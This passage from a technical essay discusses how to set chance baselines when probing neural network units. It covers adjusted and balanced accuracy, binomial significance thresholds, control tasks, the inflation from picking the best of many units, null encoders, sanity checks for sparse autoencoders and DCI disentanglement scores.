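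One task shows why the accuracy of the best constant answer is a better chance level than $1/K$. The model has to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol, move to the symbol after it, and repeat this a set number of times. The answer is one of four symbols, or "null" if any step finds no earlier occurrence. With three steps and only eight symbols of input, "null" is correct 68% of the time. If the chance level were $1/5$, a model that always outputs "null" would have an adjusted accuracy of 0.60. For inputs of 32 symbols or more, the best constant answer is right only about a quarter of the time. The chance level therefore has to change with input length as well as with the task.

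Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved at an adjusted accuracy of 0.90. This requires a raw accuracy of 95% when two answers are equally common and about 97% in the eight-symbol case. They leave accuracy unadjusted for tasks whose answer is a whole sequence, because models that fail these tasks generally score near 0. They report one exception, a bracket-matching task on which always giving the same answer is right about 25% of the time. Models that failed this task on long inputs scored between 20% and 33%, which would look like partial success to a reader who didn't know this.

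### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy deals with unequal classes by changing $a$ instead of $r$. It is the average, over classes, of the fraction of each class that the probe gets right (the recall):

$$B = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{correct answers in class } k}{\text{inputs in class } k} .$$

If the probe's answers are independent of the true class, its expected recall on class $k$ is $q_k$. The $q_k$ add up to 1, so the expected balanced accuracy is $1/K$ whatever the class frequencies. The adjusted form is therefore $(B - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$. The constant unit has recalls of 1 and 0, so $B = 0.50$ and the adjusted score is 0. The informative unit has recalls of 0.89 and 0.80, so $B = 0.84$ and the adjusted score is 0.69. Unlike kappa, this score stays the same if one class becomes rarer.

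*NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this score to compare pretrained models of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded from the scalp. It fits linear probes to the frozen models on tasks with 2 to 40 classes. For tasks in which a person controls a computer through brain activity, it rescales adjusted balanced accuracy so that chance is 50% and perfect performance is 100%. A raw balanced accuracy of 60% stays at 60% with two classes but becomes about 79% with forty. A reader who mistakes these figures for raw accuracies will overestimate how often the 40-class probes are right.

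Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of a probe's detections are false, which is a serious weakness when the rare class is the one that matters. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 ten-second windows of EEG, about 28 hours of recording, contain a seizure. A probe flags 18 of them, along with 5% of the other windows. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925 and its adjusted score is 0.85, but 499 of its 517 alarms are false. Its kappa is only 0.06 because of these false alarms. Raw accuracy is no help, because a probe that never reports a seizure would score 99.8%, higher than this probe's 95.0%.

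Kontras and colleagues make the same criticism of AUROC, that it ignores how rare seizures are. AUROC is the probability that a random seizure window gets a higher score than a random window without a seizure. They prefer the fraction of seizures detected at 0.1 to 100 false alarms per hour. Across seven datasets, the rank correlation between this measure and AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.81, so the model with the highest AUROC may not be the best by their measure.

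With many classes, balanced accuracy can hide a complete failure on one of them. A probe that is perfect on nine classes and always wrong on the tenth has a balanced accuracy of 0.90. If the tenth class is the reason for the experiment, researchers should report its recall and precision separately.

### Chance on a finite test set

On a finite test set, a guesser may be lucky or unlucky, so chance is a distribution of accuracies and $r$ is only its mean. If the test inputs are independent and the guesser has probability $r$ of being right on each, the probability of at least $z$ correct answers out of $n$ is

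$$P(z) = \sum_{i=z}^{n} \binom{n}{i} r^i (1 - r)^{n-i} .$$

The binomial threshold is the smallest accuracy $z/n$ for which $P(z)$ is below a chosen level, usually 0.05. For 40 inputs and two balanced classes, $P(25)$ is 0.077 and $P(26)$ is 0.040, so the threshold is 26 out of 40, or 65%, which is an adjusted accuracy of 0.30. An adjusted accuracy of 0.25 on 40 inputs is therefore little evidence that a unit encodes anything. The threshold falls to about 54% with 400 inputs and 51% with 4,000. Kontras and colleagues give the example of a guesser reaching 75% on 40 two-class inputs, which happens slightly more than once in a thousand attempts.

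The adjustment itself makes luck matter more when the chance level is high. The standard deviation of a guesser's adjusted accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{(1 - r)\,n}} ,$$

which for 1,000 inputs is 0.03 if $r = 0.5$ and 0.09 if $r = 0.9$. Features with one dominant class therefore need more test data for the same precision.

Kontras and colleagues mark a threshold for each dataset, using $r = 1/K$ and the 0.05 level. Many of their probes for brain-controlled computing scored above 50% on the rescaled measure but below the threshold. Passing the threshold only rules out luck: in tasks where people imagined moving part of their body, most EEG models passed on unfiltered recordings but fell below the threshold once the researchers filtered out signals such as eye movements.

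The threshold can also be wrong if its assumptions don't hold. Inputs from one person or one sentence tend to be alike, so a test set may contain less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated inputs would. Kontras and colleagues also apply the binomial formula, which describes raw accuracy, to balanced accuracy. This works when the classes are equal in size, but balanced accuracy varies more when one class is rare. With 36 inputs in one class and 4 in the other, coin-toss guesses would reach a balanced accuracy of at least 65% about 14% of the time, not the 4% given by the binomial formula. Label shuffling avoids this error if the researcher calculates balanced accuracy for each shuffle and uses the 95th percentile as the threshold. Both methods apply to one unit chosen in advance, and picking the best of many units requires a higher threshold.

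### Control tasks

All the baselines so far estimate how well a guesser would do without the unit. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead measure how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels. They used ELMo, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the sentence. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

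In the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag and used it for all occurrences of that word. "Run" might count as an adjective everywhere, and "the" as a plural noun. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word from its representation and memorising the tag. It can then get the tag right on new sentences, as long as the word appeared in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are results for three probes on ELMo's first layer, in percent:

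| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, hidden layer of size 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, hidden layer of size 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Uniform guessing over 45 tags would be right only 2.2% of the time, so adjusting for it would hide this difference. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

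Each distinct word should have one random tag, shared by all its occurrences. If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would help on new sentences, and accuracy would fall to the level found by shuffling labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, loosely describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which could mean one label per word or one per occurrence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original design, with one random tag for each distinct word. This design works only if the tagged items, such as words, recur in both the training and the test data.

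Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising words. However, selectivity is a plain difference and isn't divided by $1 - r$, as adjusted accuracy is. With control accuracy as $r$, the linear probe's adjusted accuracy is 0.90 on both layers, so the second layer's advantage disappears. With the large neural network as the probe, the second layer stays ahead, with 0.75 against 0.63.

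A probe can score lower on the real task than on the control. In one of Hewitt and Liang's tasks, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word followed one of three fixed rules: it always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The large neural network probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) was −0.7. The three rules may be easier to learn than English syntax, so this result doesn't mean that ELMo, the model being probed, encodes no grammar.

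### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that gives each known word its tag and each unknown word the most common tag. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation.

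Their alternative is to keep the task and change the representation. They take the mutual information between the tag and a word's representation in BERT, another language model, and subtract the mutual information between the tag and a fixed representation of the same word that ignores its sentence. The difference, which they call the gain, is the information that context adds. For English parts of speech, the estimated gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy of the tags, and it was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates show that even these probes were imperfect.

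This approach addresses a different question from Hewitt and Liang's. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only something about English, not about BERT. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't settle how to measure this. Limiting the probe, as Hewitt and Liang do, is a crude way to study it.

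Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods tested when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe reached 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe memorises well or that the representation makes words easy to recognise.

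*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This total includes the bits needed to describe or train the probe. Arbitrary tags take many bits to transmit because each word's tag has to be learned separately, so memorisation increases description length even when accuracy is high. The experiments use Hewitt and Liang's data and a default probe with low selectivity, and the paper argues that description length removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

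Memorisation is usually a smaller concern for single-unit probes, because a simple probe on one number can't tell thousands of words apart. Its accuracy on a control task should therefore be close to that of guessing. Control tasks are more useful for probes on all units, which may reach high accuracy by memorising the label of each input.

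## Noise units and the best score among many

A guesser's accuracy is the right chance level when a researcher chooses the unit before seeing any scores. More often, the researcher probes every unit and reports the best one, but the best of many noise units scores well above a guesser by luck.

Suppose a feature has two equally common classes and we have labels for 100 inputs. Each noise unit is on or off at random, and its probe answers one class for "on" and the other for "off". These probes average an accuracy of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 1,000 noise units has an accuracy of about 0.66. With $r = 0.50$, its adjusted accuracy is 0.32, although it encodes nothing. With 10,000 labelled inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.005, and the best of the 1,000 has an accuracy of about 0.516 and an adjusted accuracy of 0.03.

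These figures assume that the class that goes with "on" was fixed in advance. If each probe instead uses whichever of the two rules scores higher, every unit has two chances to score well by luck, and the best of 1,000 reaches about 0.67 on 100 inputs.

Luck can also make the wrong unit score highest. Suppose one additional unit encodes the feature, with an accuracy of 0.60 on unlimited data. On 100 inputs, the best noise unit will usually score higher than this unit, but on 10,000 inputs this unit will score highest practically every time.

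### How fast the best score grows

Among $m$ noise units, the expected number that score more than $t$ standard deviations above the mean is at most about $m e^{-t^2/2}$. This falls to one at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln m}$, so the best unit is roughly that many standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by the standard deviation of a guesser's adjusted accuracy gives

$$A_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{r}{1 - r}} \, \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} ,$$

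where $n$ is the number of labelled inputs. With two balanced classes, the first factor is 1. For 1,000 units and 100 inputs the formula gives 0.37, somewhat above the true value of 0.32.

The best score grows slowly with the number of units. Going from 1,000 noise units to 65,000, the size of a large SAE, raises the best accuracy on 100 inputs only from 0.66 to 0.71. The number of inputs matters more, since quadrupling it halves the excess over chance. For the dSprites results, which used ten or so units and 737,280 images, the formula gives an excess of less than 0.003, so selecting the best unit has no visible effect there.

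Because of the first factor, chance raises the best adjusted accuracy more when a feature has fewer classes. With 100 inputs and ten balanced classes, the best of 1,000 noise units has a raw accuracy of about 0.21 and an adjusted accuracy of about 0.12. With two classes, the adjusted accuracy is 0.32. The best adjusted scores for different features are therefore comparable only when there are enough inputs to make both of these noise scores small.

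The threshold for statistical significance also has to rise. For a single unit chosen in advance, the binomial threshold at the 0.05 level is 59 correct answers out of 100, and about 44 of the 1,000 noise units would pass it. The threshold has to be 70 to keep the probability of any noise unit passing under 0.05.

### Replacing the network with noise

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, measured how several scores respond to pure noise. They built a "null encoder", which ignores the input and gives each unit a random number between 0 and 1, so any score above zero is a false positive. They varied the number of units $m$, features $d$ and inputs $n$. They found nearly the same pattern with normally distributed noise.

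The score Joshi and colleagues examined most closely is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Like SNC, it pairs each feature with a different unit, but it picks the pairing with the highest total absolute correlation and then averages the correlations of the pairs. They reviewed 62 papers on recovering the underlying features of data, and 25 used this score. In work on classifiers, MCC usually stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between one two-class probe's answers and the true classes. That coefficient involves no search for the best unit, so the results below are not about it.

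With as many units as features, the null encoder had these mean correlation coefficients:

| Units per input ($m/n$) | Predicted by $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$ | Reported for noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the inflation depends on $m/n$ and hardly at all on the number of units per feature. They recommend keeping $m/n$ below 0.1 by using more inputs or fewer units.

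Noise inflates this score, but the reported values are hard to explain. The predicted values in the table correspond to $m = 10$, so a ratio of 0.5 means 20 inputs. Over 20 inputs, the largest of ten correlations between a feature and a noise unit averages about 0.43. Pairing each feature with a different unit can't score higher than giving every feature its best unit, so noise should score at most about 0.43, not 0.83. Even with five units and ten inputs, the limit is only about 0.5. Joshi and colleagues attribute the excess over their prediction to a loose approximation for small $m$ and to more frequent extreme values in small samples. But the approximation is too high for ten units, so it can't explain scores above the prediction. Correlations also can't exceed 1, which makes extreme values rarer than a normal curve predicts.

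The ratio $m/n$ is also unreliable, because the formula depends on $\ln m$ and $n$ separately. Joshi and colleagues describe an image benchmark with 64 units and 500 inputs, for which the ratio and the formula both give about 0.13. They also mention language models with 4,096 units and a few hundred inputs. With 400 inputs, the ratio is about 10, but the formula gives only 0.20. The rule of 0.1 is therefore too strict for wide representations and rather lenient for narrow ones. An SAE with 65,000 units would need 650,000 inputs to satisfy it, although 10,000 are enough to bring the formula's value down to 0.05. Ten units would need only 100 inputs, and a noise unit could still score almost 0.2.

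The ratio does determine the size of a different error. If someone fits a linear regression to all $m$ noise units and scores it on the same $n$ inputs, $R^2$, the fraction of the feature's variance that the regression appears to explain, is about $m/n$. Ten noise units would seem to explain half of the variance over 20 inputs. Scoring on held-out inputs removes this error. Joshi and colleagues scored $R^2$ this way, and because it also involves no search for the best unit, it stayed near zero for every combination they tried.

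The disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams, which Joshi and colleagues call DCI-D, fell between the two. It was close to zero when inputs were plentiful and rose moderately when they were scarce, especially with few units per feature. The probe should give noise units a weight of zero, but on a small sample it gives a few of them some weight by accident. A unit with one accidental weight has all its importance on one feature, which raises the score. Scores based on mutual information also rose above zero.

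### Correcting for the choice of unit

The most direct remedy is to choose the unit on one part of the data and score it on another. If we choose the best of the 1,000 noise units on 50 inputs, its average accuracy on 50 new ones is 0.50. The test inputs have to stay out of both the training and the choice. If a researcher trains 1,000 probes on training data, scores them all on test data and reports the highest score, that score is again inflated by chance, even though all the scores are held-out.

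Splitting the data corrects the score but leaves only 50 inputs for choosing a unit, so the unit with a true accuracy of 0.60 is even more likely to lose to a noise unit. The held-out score would then be about 0.50, and the researcher might conclude that no unit encodes the feature. To leave more data for the choice, the researcher can divide the data into ten parts, choose a unit on nine and score it on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. Different repetitions may choose different units, so the average score describes the whole procedure rather than a particular unit.

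If there are too few labels to split, the researcher can shuffle them repeatedly instead, each time scoring every unit against the shuffled labels and recording only the highest score. For the 1,000 noise units and 100 inputs, the recorded scores average 0.66, and fewer than 5% of them reach 0.70. Rescoring only the winning unit after each shuffle would be a mistake, because it ignores the search and so gives an average of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.59.

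Shuffling also accounts for units that resemble each other. If the 1,000 units were 100 copies each of ten noise units, the best accuracy would be only about 0.58. Shuffling the labels would give this figure, while the formula with $m = 1{,}000$ would overcorrect.

The average of the recorded scores is a poor substitute for $r$ when a unit is clearly better than the noise. Suppose one unit has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the rest are noise. This unit has the best score without luck, so its score isn't inflated, but using $r = 0.66$ would lower its adjusted accuracy from 0.60 to 0.41. Shuffling is a good way to test whether the best unit is better than chance, but a held-out score is a better estimate of how well it encodes the feature.

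A third remedy is to report the real encoder's score next to that of a null encoder, which carries no information. Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score on such an encoder, with the same numbers of units, features and inputs. The null score then reflects the whole calculation, including biases added by steps such as binning or replacing negative scores with zero. The paper allows either a random or a constant encoder, but only the random one helps here, because a unit that never varies can't match a feature by chance. Uniform noise is a crude stand-in for SAE units, most of which are off on almost every input. Shuffling the real units' values across inputs, while keeping all the values for one input together, preserves how often each unit is on and which units are on together.

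### Random functions of the input

People also use "random unit" to mean a weighted sum of a model's activations, with the weights drawn at random. This differs from a noise unit because, once the weights are drawn, it always has the same value on the same input. It may therefore carry real information about a feature.

For example, suppose a model has 100 units of its own, and one class of a feature shifts their activations by four standard deviations along some direction. A probe that projects the activations onto this direction is about 98% accurate. A unit with random weights projects them onto a random direction, whose cosine similarity to the right one is typically about 0.1. It picks up a tenth of the shift, which gives an accuracy of about 58%. Among 1,000 such units, the best has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 and an accuracy of about 74%.

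The best random function scores well because of a lucky draw of weights, not a lucky sample of labels. It would therefore keep its 74% accuracy on any number of new inputs, whereas the best noise unit would fall back to 50%. Split data, shuffled labels and a null encoder would all correctly indicate that the random function carries information, but none would show whether training had anything to do with it. To find out what training contributed, we have to compare the trained units with the same number of untrained ones that receive the same activations.

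### SAEs with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, training them on two language models. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions that units add to the reconstruction keep their random starting values while the encoder trains normally. In the "soft-frozen decoder", these directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the "frozen encoder", the weights that determine what each unit responds to stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

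For sparse probing, they trained a probe on the one unit whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without a concept. The concepts included professions, sentiment, natural and programming languages, and news topics. The chance level was 0.50. The next table shows the results for SAEs with 73,728 units on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns are calculated from the raw scores and do not appear in the paper. The final column adjusts the fully trained SAE's accuracy, using the restricted SAE's accuracy as $r$.

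| SAE | Raw accuracy | Adjusted, $r = 0.50$ | Trained SAE, with this one as $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.44 | – |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The abstract reports the first two rows as 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.69 for the frozen-decoder SAE. The trained SAE's adjusted accuracy is 0.44 when the floor is guessing, but only about 0.10, using the rounded figures, when the floor is the frozen-decoder SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that sparse probing can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful units. They suggest that a large dictionary is enough to produce high scores, because among tens of thousands of units "some will inevitably correlate with concept clusters by chance".

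"By chance" could refer to either kind of luck. Luck with the labels is an unlikely explanation because, as Chanin describes it, the benchmark reports accuracy on test data. Even if the same inputs were used to choose and score the units, the best of 73,728 noise units would reach 0.64 only with fewer than about 300 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, it would reach about 0.57. One of the restricted SAEs explained none of the variance in the activations of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which suggests that its units were dead. Its accuracy was exactly 0.500, so the procedure itself doesn't seem to raise scores above 0.50.

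Luck with the weights is a better explanation, but only for the frozen-encoder SAE. Apart from their thresholds, its units are random functions of the activations, and the best of 73,728 of them may well line up with a concept. The frozen-decoder SAE, which has the higher score, has a trained encoder, so training determines what its units respond to. The decoder plays no part in sparse probing, since the probe uses only the units' values. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its units, and accuracy with five units went from 0.858 to 0.857.

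The figure of 0.69 therefore shows that an encoder can learn useful units even with random decoder directions, not that random units do almost as well as trained ones. The frozen encoder is the right comparison for that second claim, and the trained SAE's gain over it is 0.23, not 0.10. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same comparison for two SAE designs on three layers, one of them in the Llama model. The gain over the better of two frozen encoders in each case ranges from 0.15 to 0.37. A direct test of their explanation would vary the number of random units and check whether accuracy rises with it, but in all their main comparisons the SAE had 32 times as many units as the layer.

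The gain is larger when the probe can use five units. On layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.849 and the frozen encoder 0.731, a gain of 0.44 with the frozen encoder as the floor. Chanin found almost the same gain with a different control. He took a published SAE with about 16,000 units on the same layer, replaced its weights with random ones, and set a single threshold so that about as many units were active as before. Five-unit accuracy was 0.858 for the trained SAE and 0.744 for the random one, a gain of 0.45 with the random SAE as the floor. Chanin calls 0.744 a "no-information floor" and warns that people might mistake a random SAE with this score for a weak but meaningful one. The warning is fair, but units that carried no information would score about 0.50, so the name is misleading.

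A trained SAE can beat a random one without having found the units researchers hope for, and nobody knows what those units are in real language models. Chanin therefore also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. Each SAE had 4,096 units, so he expected it to learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent directions. He compared 39 SAEs, most of them trained normally. For the frequent features, one-unit probing accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The correlation was 0.01 for the rare features, which the SAEs had no room to learn. This supports sparse probing as a way of ranking SAEs, at least when they differ a lot in quality.

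### Differences between runs

The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 may also be too small to interpret. Chanin ran each test in the SAEBench suite five times on the same SAE, with about 65,000 units, changing only the random seed. For one-unit sparse probing, the mean accuracy was 0.722 and the standard deviation $s$ was 0.009. If two SAEs are equally good and each is tested once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, he multiplied this by 2.78, from the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is then

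$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.009 \approx 0.035 ,$$

or 0.07 in adjusted accuracy.

This threshold applies to the SAE that Chanin tested. The standard deviations for three other SAEs were between 0.003 and 0.006, which would give thresholds between about 0.012 and 0.024. Averaging over several seeds also lowers the threshold. The accuracy of Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds, about three times Chanin's figure. The gap of 0.029 between this SAE and the one with a frozen decoder was not statistically significant, but the gap of 0.083 between it and the one with a frozen encoder was. Of their 30 comparisons between trained and restricted SAEs on one-unit probing, 21 showed significant differences. Because there were only three seeds, the other nine are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

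Picking the best of several SAEs inflates scores just as picking the best of several units does. If ten SAEs were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.009, the best would score about 0.028 above the worst on average. Chanin saw this in practice when he trained four variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each. For each seed, a different variant scored best on one-unit sparse probing.

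Using more test tasks helps detect smaller differences between scores. SAEBench's standard version of sparse probing uses five datasets. A newer version uses 113 and also tunes each probe's regularisation (the penalty on large weights) by cross-validation. On the SAE with 65,000 units, the newer version lowered the smallest reliable difference for one-unit probes from 0.035 to 0.004. Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests he examined, although variants of the same design were still hard to tell apart.

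## Turning scores into importance shares

Eastwood and Williams score disentanglement and completeness by converting the entries of the importance matrix into shares of a total. Their scheme is called DCI, after these two scores and informativeness. Chance distorts shares more than it distorts a list of accuracies, because a good unit's share depends on the scores of all the other units, including the noise units.

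### How to calculate D and C

Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of unit $i$ for feature $j$, in a network with $m$ units and $F$ features. No entry may be negative. Eastwood and Williams calculate disentanglement (D) from the rows:

1. Divide each entry by its row total, $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$. This is the share of unit $i$'s importance that belongs to feature $j$.
2. Subtract the entropy of these shares from 1, using logarithms to base $F$:

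$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{F} P_{ij} \log_F P_{ij} .$$

3. Average over the units, weighting each by its share of all the importance in the matrix:

$$D = \sum_i \rho_i D_i , \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\sum_j R_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} R_{ij}} .$$

A unit that matters for only one feature has $D_i = 1$. A unit that matters equally for all $F$ features has an entropy of 1 in base $F$, so $D_i = 0$. A dead unit has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the overall score.

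Completeness (C) uses the columns. The share of feature $j$'s importance that belongs to unit $i$ is $Q_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{kj}$, and

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} Q_{ij} \log_m Q_{ij} .$$

This is 1 if a single unit has all the importance for the feature and 0 if all $m$ units have equal importance.

Eastwood and Williams don't specify weights for averaging $C_j$ over the features. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) weights each feature by its share of the total importance, and the calculations below do the same. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) takes a simple average, but also requires every column of the matrix to add up to 1, which makes the two averages equal.

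### What raw accuracy does to the shares

Suppose one of ten units predicts a feature with two balanced classes perfectly and the other nine are noise units with a raw accuracy of 0.50. The column adds up to 1 + 9 × 0.50 = 5.5, so the perfect unit gets only 18% of the importance and each noise unit gets 9%. The entropy of these shares in base 10 is 0.987, so C = 0.013, which is almost the lowest possible score even though only one unit encodes the feature. The adjusted accuracies are 1 for the perfect unit and 0 for the others, so the perfect unit gets 100% of the importance and C = 1.

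With raw accuracy, C also depends on the number of classes. If the feature had ten balanced classes, the noise units would score 0.10 and C would be 0.25. With forty classes, C would be 0.62. The encoding is perfect in all three cases, so C differs only because the number of classes does.

Raw accuracy can also make a noise unit look specialised. A noise unit's row contains the chance levels of the features, which on dSprites range from 1/3 for shape to 1/40 for orientation. Shape would therefore get 57% of the unit's importance, and $D_i$ would be 0.30. A network made entirely of noise units would also have D = 0.30. After adjustment, all its entries are zero, so D is undefined, which is reasonable because there is no importance to divide.

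The adjustment works this well only if noise units score exactly at chance. Since shares can't be negative, researchers have to replace negative scores with zero, which leaves noise units with a small positive average score, as in SNC. With two balanced classes and $n$ test inputs, this average is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.004 for 10,000 inputs. Nine noise units would add 0.036 to the column's total, leaving the perfect unit with 97% of the importance, but 999 noise units would add about 4, reducing its share to 20%.

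One remedy is to set to zero every entry that could easily be due to luck. In this example, the best of the 999 noise units would have an adjusted accuracy above 0.04 less than 5% of the time. A cut-off of 0.04 would therefore usually give the perfect unit the whole column, but it would also remove units that carry a little real information.

### When a noise unit learns shape

Mahon and colleagues use their toy network to argue that many scores, including DCI, can fall when a network improves. In the original network, unit 1 predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each, and unit 2 is noise. In the modified network, unit 1 is unchanged, and unit 2 predicts shape with 70% accuracy but still carries no information about colour.

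In their appendix, Mahon and colleagues calculate D and C for both networks with code from a software library that Locatello and colleagues released. They fill the importance matrix in three ways. In each cell below, the first number is for colour and the second for shape:

| Measure | Unit 1, both networks | Unit 2, original | Unit 2, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.70 |
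| Adjusted accuracy | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.40 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.189, 0.189 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.119 |

With adjusted accuracy, unit 1 in the original network is equally important for both features, so its $D_i$ is 0. Unit 2 has no weight, so D is also 0. Unit 1 has all the importance in both columns, so C is 1. The mean of D and C is 0.50.

In the modified network, the entries add up to 1.40. Unit 1 still has $D_i = 0$, but unit 2 has $D_i = 1$ and a weight of 0.40/1.40, so D = 0.29. Colour still has $C_j = 1$, with a weight of 0.50/1.40 = 0.36. The importance for shape is now split 56% to 44% between the units, so its $C_j$ is only 0.009, with a weight of 0.64. This gives C = 0.36, and the mean of D and C is 0.32.

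The same calculation for all three measures gives these results:

| Measure | D, original | D, modified | C, original | C, modified | Mean, original | Mean, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Adjusted accuracy | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Mahon and colleagues' code contains a small mistake. It sets unit 2's adjusted accuracy on shape to 0.2, which is the gain over chance before dividing by $1 - r$. The correct value is 0.4, which they use elsewhere in the same appendix. With 0.2, D would be 0.17, C 0.50 and their mean 0.33, so the mean would still fall.

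The mean falls with all three measures. With raw accuracy the fall is easy to miss, because the noise in the entries pushes every score close to zero. Adjusting for chance makes it easier to see. Even if unit 2 predicted shape perfectly, the adjusted accuracies would give D = 0.50 and C = 0.31, and their mean of 0.41 would still be lower than when unit 2 was noise. Mutual information would give a mean of 0.59, because it puts a perfect unit much further ahead of one with 75% accuracy (1 bit against 0.19).

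Scores based on gaps between units fall too. The SAP score drops from 0.25 to 0.15 because the best unit's lead on shape shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. The mutual information gap (MIG) drops from 0.19 to 0.13. It is the same kind of gap, measured in mutual information and divided by the feature's entropy. SNC, however, rises from 0.25 to 0.45 because it assigns a different unit to each feature. Shape therefore gets unit 2 in both networks, and that unit's adjusted accuracy on shape rises from 0 to 0.40.

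### Is the modified network better?

Mahon and colleagues argue that it is, because the modified network is closer to the ideal one, in which unit 1 encodes only colour and unit 2 encodes only shape. To reach the ideal, the original network would need unit 2 to learn shape and unit 1 to lose it. The modified network needs only the second change. It also has a unit that responds to shape but not colour, which is useful for labelling the units.

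However, the modified network is no better for predicting shape. Its best unit still has an accuracy of 75%. If the two units make their errors independently, a probe on both can't do better, because it should follow unit 1 whenever they disagree. For the same reason, Mahon and colleagues' other score, neuron knockout, doesn't change. It measures how much accuracy a probe on all the units loses when researchers remove the unit assigned to a feature. In the modified network, removing unit 2 doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy on shape because unit 1 is still there.

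Shape has also become harder to isolate, since two units now carry information about it instead of one. This is a drawback under the strict definition of disentanglement that Mahon and colleagues mostly adopt, in which each feature has its own unit. The duplication is harmless under the looser definition, which allows several units to encode the same feature as long as each unit encodes only one feature.

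D and C describe these changes accurately when reported separately. D rises because unit 2 is now informative about a single feature, and C falls because two units now encode shape. Eastwood and colleagues report D and C separately because the scores measure different properties. Averaging them is misleading because it treats a loss of completeness as equivalent to an equal loss of disentanglement. For anyone who wants units with a single meaning, the modified network is better, and D is the relevant score.

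### Dead units and the base of the logarithm

C has another problem, which appears when networks have different numbers of units. If two units share the importance for a feature equally, the entropy is $\log_m 2$, so

$$C_j = 1 - \log_m 2 .$$

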